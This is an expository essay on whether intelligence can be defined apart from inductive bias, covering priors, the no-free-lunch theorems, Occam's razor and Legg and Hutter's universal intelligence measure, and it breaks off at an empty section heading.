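# Whether intelligence can be defined apart from inductive bias

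## The argument in six steps, and the terms it uses

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of its data to another that fits the data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, but it applies to people too. A child who has met two barking dogs and expects the third to bark has an inductive bias. No learner can generalize beyond its data without one, and a bias that works well on one kind of problem can work badly on another. Some writers on artificial intelligence and cognition conclude that calling a system "intelligent" means that its bias suits some set of problems, usually the ones people care about, rather than that it has some quality of its own. Others hold that intelligence is a single capacity that could be defined and measured in any system.

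### Learners, domains and biases

A learner here is any system, living or built, that turns observations into predictions or actions in new situations, such as a rat in a maze, a physicist or a spam filter. A domain is a set of problems together with how often each one arises. Two doctors who consider the same list of diseases work in different domains if fevers are due to malaria far more often in one clinic than in the other.

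A finite record does not determine what comes next. For example, the formula 2n fits the record 2, 4, 6 and gives 8 as the next number. But the formula 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) also fits for any number c, and its fourth value is 8 + 6c, so a suitable c can make it any number. The same method works for a longer record, with one more factor in the extra term for each added number.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied this lesson to machine learning in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins later quoted and broadened. A learner without such a basis, as Riddle (1999) put it in course notes, has no rational ground for classifying a case it has not seen.

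A small example shows why. Suppose objects differ in colour (red or blue), shape (round or square) and size (large or small), and a concept is any set of objects. There are eight possible objects and so 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. A teacher has one concept in mind and tells the learner that it includes the large red round object and the small red square one but not the large blue round one. A learner that rules out no concepts in advance now has 32 left. For each of the five unlabelled objects, 16 of those concepts include it and 16 leave it out. Labelling more objects never breaks this tie for the ones still unlabelled. Now take a learner that assumes the concept is a conjunction of features, such as "red" or "red and round". Only "red" fits the three labels, and it settles all five remaining cases, though it gets at least one of them wrong if the teacher's concept is not a conjunction.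 The Candidate-Elimination algorithm, which Riddle discusses, can generalise because it makes this assumption.

Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, as reported in Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007), also defines a program's bias as the set of assumptions that must be added to the data for the program's outputs to follow logically. For example, the observation of one white swan entails that the next will be white only if we add a premise such as "all swans are the same colour".

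### One red ball, three predictions

A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Yudkowsky's illustration is an urn of ten balls, red and white, from which someone draws without putting the balls back. Imagine three learners who differ only in what they believe about how the urn came to be filled. One knows that it holds five red balls and five white. Another believes that someone picked a number p between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and then made each ball red with probability p; this is the prior behind the rule of succession of the French mathematician Laplace. The last believes that an independent toss of a fair coin settled the colour of each ball. (Yudkowsky has a monkey here that throws in red balls a quarter of the time. A fair coin makes the comparison cleaner.)

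Before the first draw, all three learners put the chance of red at 1/2. The first ball is red. For the learner who knows the contents, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the chance of another red falls to 4/9. For the coin-toss learner it stays at 1/2, since one toss doesn't affect another. For the Laplacean learner, the chance of two reds in a row is the average of p² over all values of p, which is 1/3, and the chance of one red is the average of p, which is 1/2. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gives 2/3 as the chance of another red. After r reds in m draws, the Laplacean learner puts the chance that the next ball is red at (r + 1)/(m + 2), a formula Zabell (1989) derives.

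The figure of 2/3 surprises many people, but it can be proved with almost no algebra. Laplace's prior makes every number of red balls from none to ten equally likely. Paterson and Stinson (2024), in *Daniel Litt's Probability Puzzle*, repeat an argument for urns of this kind that they credit to George Lowther. We put eleven balls in a row, pick one at random, paint everything to its left white and everything to its right red, and throw it away. We then draw a ball from the remaining ten and find that it is red, so it lay to the right of the discarded one. The next ball we draw is equally likely to have lain to the left of both, between them, or to the right of both, and it is red in the last two cases. The mathematician Daniel Litt put the question to readers on X in January 2024, using a hundred balls, red and green. According to *Urn puzzle in Racket.Gamble*, 22.6% correctly said that red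 was more likely, while 37.1% gave the most common answer, green, which would have been right if the urn were known to be half red.

| What the learner believes about the urn | Chance that the first ball is red | Chance of red after one red | Chance of red after three reds | Chance, at the outset, of five reds running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five red and five white | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/7 | 1/252 |
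| Unknown p, all values equally likely | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/6 |
| A fair coin for each ball | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |

The same observation lowers one learner's prediction, raises another's and leaves the third's unchanged, and none of the three has made a mistake in probability. The learners can't be told apart by their first prediction, which is 1/2 for all of them. But a prior is the whole assignment of probabilities to sequences of balls, and the last column of the table shows that their priors differ from the start.

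The coin-toss learner gives every sequence of colours the same probability, so it never learns anything, however many balls it sees. The other two do learn, in opposite directions. Which of them learns well depends on the urn. Yudkowsky notes that a bias speeds up learning only if it puts its probability on sequences that occur, and that a bias favouring the wrong sequences leaves the learner worse off than one with no bias. He also warns against confusing inductive bias, a systematic direction in how one revises beliefs, with statistical bias, a systematic direction in one's errors that nobody wants for its own sake.

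### What makes a good inductive learner

A learner that can entertain more hypotheses can predict worse than one that can entertain fewer. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths shows this with a small problem. He generated 100 samples of ten points each from a quadratic curve with random noise added, and gave every sample to three learners. One fitted the best straight line, one the best quadratic, and one the best eighth-degree polynomial. Each of these families of curves contains the one before it, so the eighth-degree learner had the most hypotheses to choose from. It followed the given points most closely, but the quadratic learner predicted new points better.

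The reason lies in a standard decomposition of the error that a learner should expect on new cases:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias, in this formal sense, is the gap between the true curve and the learner's average prediction over many samples. Variance is how much the learner's predictions change from sample to sample. The straight line has a large bias because it can't follow a bent curve. The eighth-degree polynomial has almost no bias, but with only ten points it fits the noise, so its variance is very large. When Griffiths raised the number of points in each sample to 100, the quadratic and the eighth-degree polynomial had about the same variance, and the richer family's disadvantage almost disappeared.

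Bias in the formula depends on the truth, so the straight-line learner would have very little of it in a world of straight lines. Its disposition to draw straight lines is the same in every world, and Griffiths reserves the term "inductive bias" for that disposition. For him, what makes a good learner depends on the data and problems it will get. A learner that will get little data needs biases that match the problem, while one that will get plenty of data on many kinds of problems can have weaker biases. Graded priors fall in between. They favour simple curves without ruling out complicated ones, so enough evidence can still lead the learner to a complicated curve.

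People have such dispositions too, and Griffiths describes an experiment that reveals them. He and his colleagues set up 32 chains of nine people, in which each person learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Under idealised assumptions, such a chain drifts towards whatever its members found plausible before they began. By the end, 28 of the chains had settled on a rising straight line and the other four on a falling one. Griffiths cautions that a prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to a learner, including experience in other domains and the limits of working memory, so it is not a list of what is innate.

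### The six steps

With these terms in hand the argument runs as follows.

1. No learner generalises beyond its data without an inductive bias.
2. No bias is best on all problems. (The formal support comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learners do equally well on unseen cases when one averages uniformly over all possible problems.)
3. So to call a learner intelligent is to say that its bias suits some domain.
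4. The domain that speakers tacitly mean is the set of problems that matter to humans.
5. A bias suits a domain as far as the learner resembles the modelled process, that is, whatever generates the data it is trying to predict or control.
6. So no class of algorithms is intelligent as such.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about learning that mathematics can help settle. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about what a word means. Step 5 relates the learner to the world, and step 6 is the conclusion, which would trouble anyone hoping to find the algorithm of intelligence.

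### Who holds which steps

None of the authors discussed below argues for all six steps. Mitchell, Griffiths and Yudkowsky all accept the first. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept the first two in a strong form. They argue that past experience cannot supply the missing bias, because the no-free-lunch results also apply to a learner that tries to learn which bias to use, so some bias has to come from outside the data. They do not go on to step 3. They propose one bias for general use, a preference for short programs that may draw on all the information already available.

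François Chollet, an AI researcher, stated step 3 bluntly in a 2017 essay. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017), that there is no such thing as general intelligence. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, he argued, one can understand it only with respect to a specific problem, and the intelligence of an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky, who accepts step 1, disputed this within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects step 3 in a different way, by separating a system's capacity to generate outputs from the correctness of those outputs. Under this definition, correctness is relative to a domain (1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems), but capacity is not. A system that has a great deal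 of this capacity and gets things wrong therefore counts as badly calibrated, not as unintelligent.

Hansen (2017), a psychologist at Stanford, gives an early form of step 4 in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*. He begins with the first two steps. Data can be extrapolated in endless ways, the environment might follow any of them, and a bias towards some of them lowers performance wherever the others hold. If the domain is the physical universe, this loss is harmless, since nobody minds how an agent would do in a fictitious one. But Hansen observes that researchers narrow the domain further, mostly without saying so. They define general artificial intelligence by whether it accomplishes things that humans find useful, and when they ask for "common sense" they appeal to the statistics of the world as humans perceive it.

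Hansen's example is CommAI, a training environment in which a teacher sets an agent tasks through a stream of bits. Nothing in its design prevents a teacher from giving driving directions that presuppose non-Euclidean geometry, such as "drive until these parallel streets intersect". The best agent for that environment would spend time working out which geometry its teacher believes in, and that time would be wasted in a real town. Letting the agent sample many teachers first does not help, because the variety among the teachers may itself be unrealistic. Hansen wants builders to train agents in natural situations so that the agents' biases come close to human ones, partly because an agent that is enough like its teacher can use a model of itself to guess what the teacher wants. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a claim related to his about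 the human domain, that biases, genes and surroundings drive people towards "human things", which are a tiny part of what a universal learner would have to cover.

Yudkowsky and Griffiths supply a weaker version of step 5, in which the bias has to match the problem. Whether matching means resemblance, and in what respect, is a separate question. *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* measures the effect of matching with a parlour game played with five dice. Each three counts for two, each five counts for four, and every other face counts for nothing. The learner sees throws with their totals and has to find the rule. A neural network built to treat the dice as an unordered set learned the rule after six examples, while a general-purpose network needed more than a thousand. A linear regression on the face values could never find it, because no linear formula expresses the rule. If the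 rule had depended on the order of the dice, the first network could never have learned it. The essay then applies a small-scale version of step 6 to language models, arguing that transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, are not "smarter" than rival designs but have a bias that happens to fit language.

Those who accept steps 3 and 6 are roughly what *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls pluralists. The paper sorts researchers by three claims. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes with no common measure, that each can be understood only in the surroundings that formed it, and that comparing the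 intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. The paper classes Legg and Hutter's universal measure as realist, along with the ARC test, which Chollet published in 2019, two years after he had denied that general intelligence exists. Its pluralist examples are Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's criticism of the idea that success on narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence. A researcher can also hold a mixed position, such as believing in a universal process but testing systems domain by domain because no universal test is yet practical.

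They illustrate the dispute with the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping a running sum of the distances and directions it has walked. This method would fail badly in a forest, which is full of obstacles and landmarks. A realist says that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist answers that this shared problem exists only for the analyst who describes both animals in human terms. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single scale, but not the notion of general intelligence. It holds that a system might have a great deal of general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look obvious to people.

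Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish one thing from another. They suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to other agents.

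## The no-free-lunch theorems

There is a mathematical proof that no bias is best on all problems, and some people cite it as if it also ruled out general intelligence. David Wolpert proved the best-known version, which is about learning from examples, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A year later, he and William Macready published a similar theorem about search.

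### The theorem for learning

A target function assigns each input in a finite set the correct label from a finite set of labels. The inputs might be all the combinations of symptoms that a clinic could record, and the labels might be "ill" and "well". A learner sees some of the inputs with their labels and guesses the labels of the others. Any rule that turns examples into guesses counts as a learner, even one that ignores the examples.

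Wolpert measures a learner by its off-training-set error, the share of wrong guesses on inputs it has not seen, so memorizing the examples does not improve its score. In the simplest case, where every wrong guess counts the same, all learners have the same error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. That error is (k − 1)/k with k labels, or 1/2 with two, the same as random guessing. The result also holds when the examples are noisy, provided that the label a learner sees for one input does not depend on the correct labels of inputs it has not seen.

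An example with four inputs shows why. If each input can be labeled 0 or 1, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible target functions. Suppose a learner has seen the first three inputs, all labeled 1. Only two functions still fit, 1111 and 1110, which differ only on the fourth input. A learner that follows the majority guesses 1, which is right for the first function, while one that opposes the majority guesses 0, which is right for the second. Averaged over the two functions, each learner is right half the time.

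The same thing happens whatever the first three labels are. Each of the eight ways to label three inputs leaves two functions that disagree on the fourth, and any guess is right for one of the two, so every learner is right on 8 of the 16 functions. In larger cases, for any unseen input, each target function can be paired with the one that differs from it on that input alone. The learner sees the same examples from both functions and makes the same guess, so it is right for one of them. This holds for every unseen input, so the average error on unseen inputs is 1/2.

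The two learners do not have their eight successes in the same places, however.

| Number of inputs with label 1 | Functions of this kind | Following the majority is right on | Opposing the majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Predicting the majority label works when the labels are lopsided and fails on every function with two labels of each kind. Predicting the opposite label can be reasonable, as it was for the learner who knew that the urn held five red and five white balls and so lowered its estimate of red after drawing a red ball.

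Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example about oatmeal to show that learners have the same distribution of errors across possible histories, as well as the same average. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting. Each way makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one.

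### The theorem for search

A search algorithm looks for the highest or lowest value of a function that it can examine only one point at a time. Wolpert and Macready, in *The Mathematics of Search*, proved that all such algorithms perform the same, by any measure of performance, when averaged over all possible functions. Here too, only points the algorithm has not already examined count. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares an algorithm that walks downhill with one that walks uphill, judging both by how low a point they find. Averaged over all functions, they do equally well, even though walking uphill seems like the worst possible way to find a low point.

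The theorem for search depends on a kind of symmetry that real problems rarely have. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start from a sharper form of the theorem. If all functions in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on the set only when it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among its inputs gives another function in the set. Shuffling removes the slopes a search algorithm could follow, because neighbouring inputs no longer have similar values. Igel and Toussaint report that classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed in this way. For functions defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result holds only in a few extreme cases.

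### The actual world is not a uniform draw

Giving all 16 functions the same weight is equivalent to choosing each label by a fair coin toss, which was the coin-toss learner's prior in the urn example. The theorem therefore averages over worlds in which past observations don't help predict future ones, and many writers have concluded that it has little relevance to our world.

Steven Byrnes illustrates this in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* by imagining a die rolled in secret to settle the output for each input. Revealing a few of the outputs doesn't help anyone guess the others, because each roll is independent of the rest. Inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is a different sort of task. Byrnes adds that the theorem is compatible with an AI that produces brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes, which nobody would hesitate to call a superintelligence.

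Yudkowsky replies in much the same way in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. He grants that for every universe in which an action gains you five dollars, there may be another in which it loses you five, but he argues that our universe is far more orderly than one with randomly placed atoms. He also points out that human intelligence works. Brains are physical systems, so if these theorems ruled out machine intelligence in general, they would rule out human intelligence too.

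This refutes the claim that the theorems make general intelligence impossible, but it doesn't identify a good learner. Even if our world is orderly, there are many kinds of order, and a bias that suits one can be useless for another.

### As many priors on one side as on the other

Wolpert accepts that the actual world may favour some learners, but he objects that people who say so have not yet given a reason to use any particular one. A learner's expected success is the sum, over target functions, of each target's probability multiplied by the learner's success on it. The probabilities describe the world, and the sum is large when the learner succeeds on the more probable targets.

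We can calculate this using the table above. If all 16 functions are equally likely, following the majority succeeds half the time. If every number of 1s from none to four is equally likely, as under Laplace's prior, it succeeds (1 + 3/4 + 0 + 3/4 + 1)/5 = 70% of the time. If exactly two inputs have the label 1, it never succeeds. The last two priors are both non-uniform, but it is better to predict the majority label under Laplace's prior and the minority label under the other.

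Wolpert then averages over priors as well as functions. He argues that, for any two learners, loosely speaking, as many priors favour one as the other. He illustrates this with cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners, which trains each candidate on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, if wins and losses are weighted by size.

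One can find by hand targets on which anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation. Suppose there are four inputs with binary labels, the learner sees three of them, and the candidates are "follow the majority" and "oppose the majority". The learner holds back each of the three in turn, tests both candidates on it, and counts a tie as half an error. Cross-validation picks the right candidate if all four labels are the same or if there are two of each kind. But on all eight functions in which exactly one input's label differs from the other three, cross-validation picks the wrong candidate and anti-cross-validation picks the right one. Having a single exception is not a strange sort of regularity. Wolpert concedes that targets favoring anti-cross-validation are difficult to produce in general, and says he can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He thinks our trust in cross-validation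 must rest on some prior that we all share and that nobody has managed to write down.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by the move to priors over priors, because one can ask why all priors should get equal weight, just as one can for functions. The arithmetic supports their objection. A learner's expected error before it sees any data is a weighted average of its errors on the various targets, so averaging evenly over all possible priors gives the same result as using the uniform prior. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the chance that the universe presents us with a particular learning problem. They say Wolpert should have defended his own assumption instead of putting the burden of proof on his critics.

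Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers a similar charge from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. He says he has never claimed that the uniform prior is true or that it best expresses ignorance. He uses it to find out which advantages of a learner one can prove without assumptions. Schurz favours a prior on which all frequencies of 1s are equally likely, which is Laplace's again. Wolpert objects that statistical physics succeeds with the uniform prior instead, on which every pattern of up and down spins in a magnet is equally likely. That prior is useless for learning about the sky or the seasons, but physicists get correct predictions from it about gases and magnets, so different problems in the same world can call for different priors.

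The second step of the argument does not need a uniform average. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects to citing Wolpert's paper for the claim that no model is best at everything, because the lesson of Wolpert's paper is closer to "you can't learn from data without making assumptions". That claim follows from a weaker result, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer. For every learner that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. One such situation has a target that contradicts all the first learner's guesses about unseen inputs. A second learner that always guesses this target, whatever the data, makes no errors there.

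The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar trick in 1963 for methods that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. For any computable method, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the opposite of what the method predicts. The method is always wrong, but the sequence is computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. Step 2 requires only this result, which does not depend on a prior over worlds.

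### Free lunches

In *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) examined how some learners can be better than others without any assumption about the target. One source of these "free lunches" is the way we score errors. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the error is the square of the distance between guess and label. A learner that always guesses 1/2 has an error of 1/4 each time, while one that always guesses 0 or 1 has an error of 1/2 on average over all targets. The first learner does better by hedging and learns nothing from the data.

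One learner can beat another on most targets even when their average error is the same. Suppose a learner sees the labels of three inputs chosen at random from the four and predicts the fourth. If all four labels agree, following the majority is never wrong. If one label differs from the rest, it is wrong a quarter of the time, and if there are two labels of each kind, it is always wrong. Guessing by coin toss is wrong half the time on every target. Following the majority therefore does better than the coin on 10 of the 16 functions and worse on 6. The averages are still equal because its losses are bigger than most of its wins. This is why Wolpert puts "as many" in quotation marks.

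Schurz builds his answer to Hume's problem of induction on free lunches of this sort. He considers a learner that combines the predictions of several forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. Without any assumption about the future, its total score provably will not fall far behind that of the best forecaster. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. Under ordinary Bayesian decision theory, he says, such head-to-head comparisons give no reason to prefer one learner to another. The guarantee is also relative to the forecasters, so if they all predict badly, the learner will too.

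### A bias towards compressible problems

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, accept the theorem but reject its uniform average. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, they write, a uniform average over its possible colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. They propose giving simple targets more weight and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. Their prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, covers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

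Under this prior, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner does better than chance, even when its training examples leave only a fixed number of inputs unseen. The function that labels every input 1 has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are. Programs for functions that match it on all the training examples but differ later must specify where the change occurs, and the share of the prior held by those functions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A learner that has seen a long run of 1s therefore does well to guess 1 again. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it only shows that the advantage is greater than zero.

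They get more from a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits its examples. When the inputs are themselves easy to describe and a small share of them serves for training, its error is at most about

2 × (complexity of the target in bits) / (number of training examples)

apart from some constants. For example, if a 500-bit program describes the target and a random 100,000 out of ten million inputs have known labels, the learner gets no more than about 1% of the rest wrong, or perhaps 2% with the constants included. For a target with no pattern the complexity is about as large as the number of inputs, and the bound promises nothing.

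Even this learner needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and let the correct label be the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, all labeled 0, concludes that the label is always 0 and is wrong about the other eight. If a coin toss decides which strings it sees, it will probably find the right rule. In practice, the complexities can only be approximated, for example with ordinary compression software, because no program can compute them exactly. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the computer or language it is written for, and this can make a large difference to small problems.

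Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another. They agree that it is still a bias, and Wolpert responds that arguments from program length assume a particular prior. Byrnes points out that Solomonoff's method does worse than chance forever on some sequences. So the two sides agree about the mathematics, but Lattimore and Hutter think it reasonable to assume that the world has compressible patterns, while Wolpert insists that this is still an assumption.

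### Guarantees relative to a model

Textbooks contain many theorems showing that some learning methods work, which seems to conflict with the claim that no learner is better than another without assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by distinguishing a method from the assumptions a user gives it. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model (a set of candidate rules). Most of the bias is in the model, which the user chooses anew for each application. One can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it is given.

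Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the model contains N rules and the learner has n independent examples from a fixed source, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With ten thousand examples, this bound is less than two percentage points for a thousand rules and less than three for a million. It holds for any source. A contrary method that picks the rule with the most errors ends up equally close to the worst rule in the model. In this sense, picking the rule with the fewest errors is the better method, and the same reasoning favours cross-validation over its opposite.

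Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, under which both methods have the same average error. Averaging uniformly amounts to settling the labels by coin toss. If there are many examples for the size of the model, every rule in the model will then be wrong about half the time on unseen inputs. The good method still finds the best rule, but that rule does little better than guessing.

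Such a guarantee leaves open whether the model is any good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies the distinction to the preference for simple hypotheses and argues that this preference can be justified relative to a model, but not absolutely. One can defend a model by pointing to past experience, but that inference has its own assumptions, and the defence soon runs into Hume's problem. The method also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their distinction doesn't fit deep learning neatly. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the choice of network accounts for little of the bias, and much of it comes from the training procedure.

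### Why the fit need not be with humans

On every account discussed here, a learner succeeds because its bias fits the world in which it learns, so an explanation of its success has to include the regularities it exploits. The ability of neural networks to approximate any continuous function can't fully explain their success, though people sometimes offer it as the explanation. Networks would have the same ability in a world without patterns, where they would learn nothing, and other methods that can approximate the same functions often learn less well. "She solved the problem because she is intelligent" is incomplete for the same reason, unless we can say which features of the problem her way of thinking suited.

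None of this makes the fit specific to humans. The proof with 16 functions would be the same for an octopus. So the fourth step of the argument, that speakers tacitly mean the problems that matter to humans, needs separate evidence about how people use the word "intelligent".

The set of all possible problems is also far larger than the set that humans care about. Fewer than one in a thousand of the ways to label a set of inputs have a program more than ten bits shorter than the list of labels, because there are too few short programs. Those few labelings include every problem with a noticeable pattern. If a learner made no errors on any of them, the theorem would require its average error on everything else to rise only from 50% to about 50.05%. No learner could achieve this, since some patterned targets agree on all the examples and differ afterwards. But the calculation shows that a learner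 could be vastly more general than any human with almost no added error elsewhere, and that error would fall on problems that no one could have solved except by luck.

Some of the regularities that people exploit are specific to human life, such as the grammar of a language. Others, such as the tendency of nearby places to have similar weather, are available to any animal or machine. The theorems don't determine how much of human success depends on each kind, because that depends on facts about people and the world.

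A commenter on the forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* reaches the opposite conclusion from the third step of the argument. The commenter writes that once we adopt a reasonable prior, intelligence is well defined and some things are simply smarter than others, as the language model GPT-3 is smarter than its predecessor GPT-2. This is consistent with the theorems, but they don't determine which priors are reasonable. Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence relies on a preference for short programs to determine that.

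## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

A definition of intelligence that applies to dogs, flies and chess programs can't rely on IQ scores, which compare people with one another. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt at such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for common features, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed as a formula. They write that the result is "in no way anthropocentric", and Legg and Veness (2011) make the same claim in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. If they are right, the fourth step of the argument fails for at least one sense of "intelligent", because the domain isn't the set of problems that matter to humans.

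### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should switch to another guess. Chess and mazes also fit this framework, since the environment can give a reward for whatever counts as success. The agent doesn't need to understand instructions, just as a dog can learn a trick from treats alone.

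An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour (or probabilities, if they involve chance) a program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

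There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. For this reason, Legg and Hutter say the no-free-lunch theorem, which depends on a uniform average, doesn't apply to their measure. They justify their unequal weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that IQ tests already reward this preference, since only 10 counts as the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, even though other formulas fit the sequence.

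They also want to reward good reasoning rather than luck. Suppose someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, the intelligent answer is clearly yes, but the player doesn't know that this time the questioner will shoot anyone who says it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and live. A weighted average over many environments still favours the player who noticed, because patterns that continue usually have shorter programs than patterns that break off.

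*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter check their formula against some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. An agent that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation does better than both. If it also remembers the two previous rounds, it can learn to alternate between two actions. If it looks two rounds ahead as well, it will climb a playground slide for the reward of riding down, even though resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately. Most people would rank these agents the same way. But because much of the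 human brain is specialised for information from the senses, Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as high as people.

The weights fall so fast as environments get more complex that success at most of the things people care about hardly affects the score. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. Medicine and conversation surely need much longer programs, so they would add even less. A good learner can still score high, because its ability to learn also helps in simple environments. One could object that the measure has too little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence, but it is clearly not a disguised list of human problems.

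### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The weights come from Solomonoff's prior, which dates from 1964. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present it as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that is consistent with our observations and William of Ockham's advice to discard all but the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps every computable theory but gives more weight to the simpler ones.

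The main argument for this prior is a bound on errors. Suppose a program of K bits generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a learner always guesses whichever next bit the prior makes more likely. The learner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence runs. This is because the prior gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), since the K-bit program alone contributes that much. Whenever the learner guesses wrong, the prior had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. More than K mistakes would therefore take the probability below 2^(−K), which is impossible. For example, if a 500-bit program generates a billion bits, the learner gets at most 500 of them wrong.

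AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg published their measure, extends this method from prediction to action. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence, because AIXI maximises the same quantity that the measure scores. One could also define intelligence as closeness to AIXI, which would be a definition by algorithm. However, AIXI isn't computable, because no program can calculate K.

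The measure doesn't require an agent to work like AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's first moves in a table. If the table covers enough moves, the remaining rewards hardly matter. Such a table would be absurdly large, and many people would deny that an agent using it was intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already answered this kind of objection, which goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, by saying that they don't care how an agent gets its results.

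### How one bit can reverse a ranking

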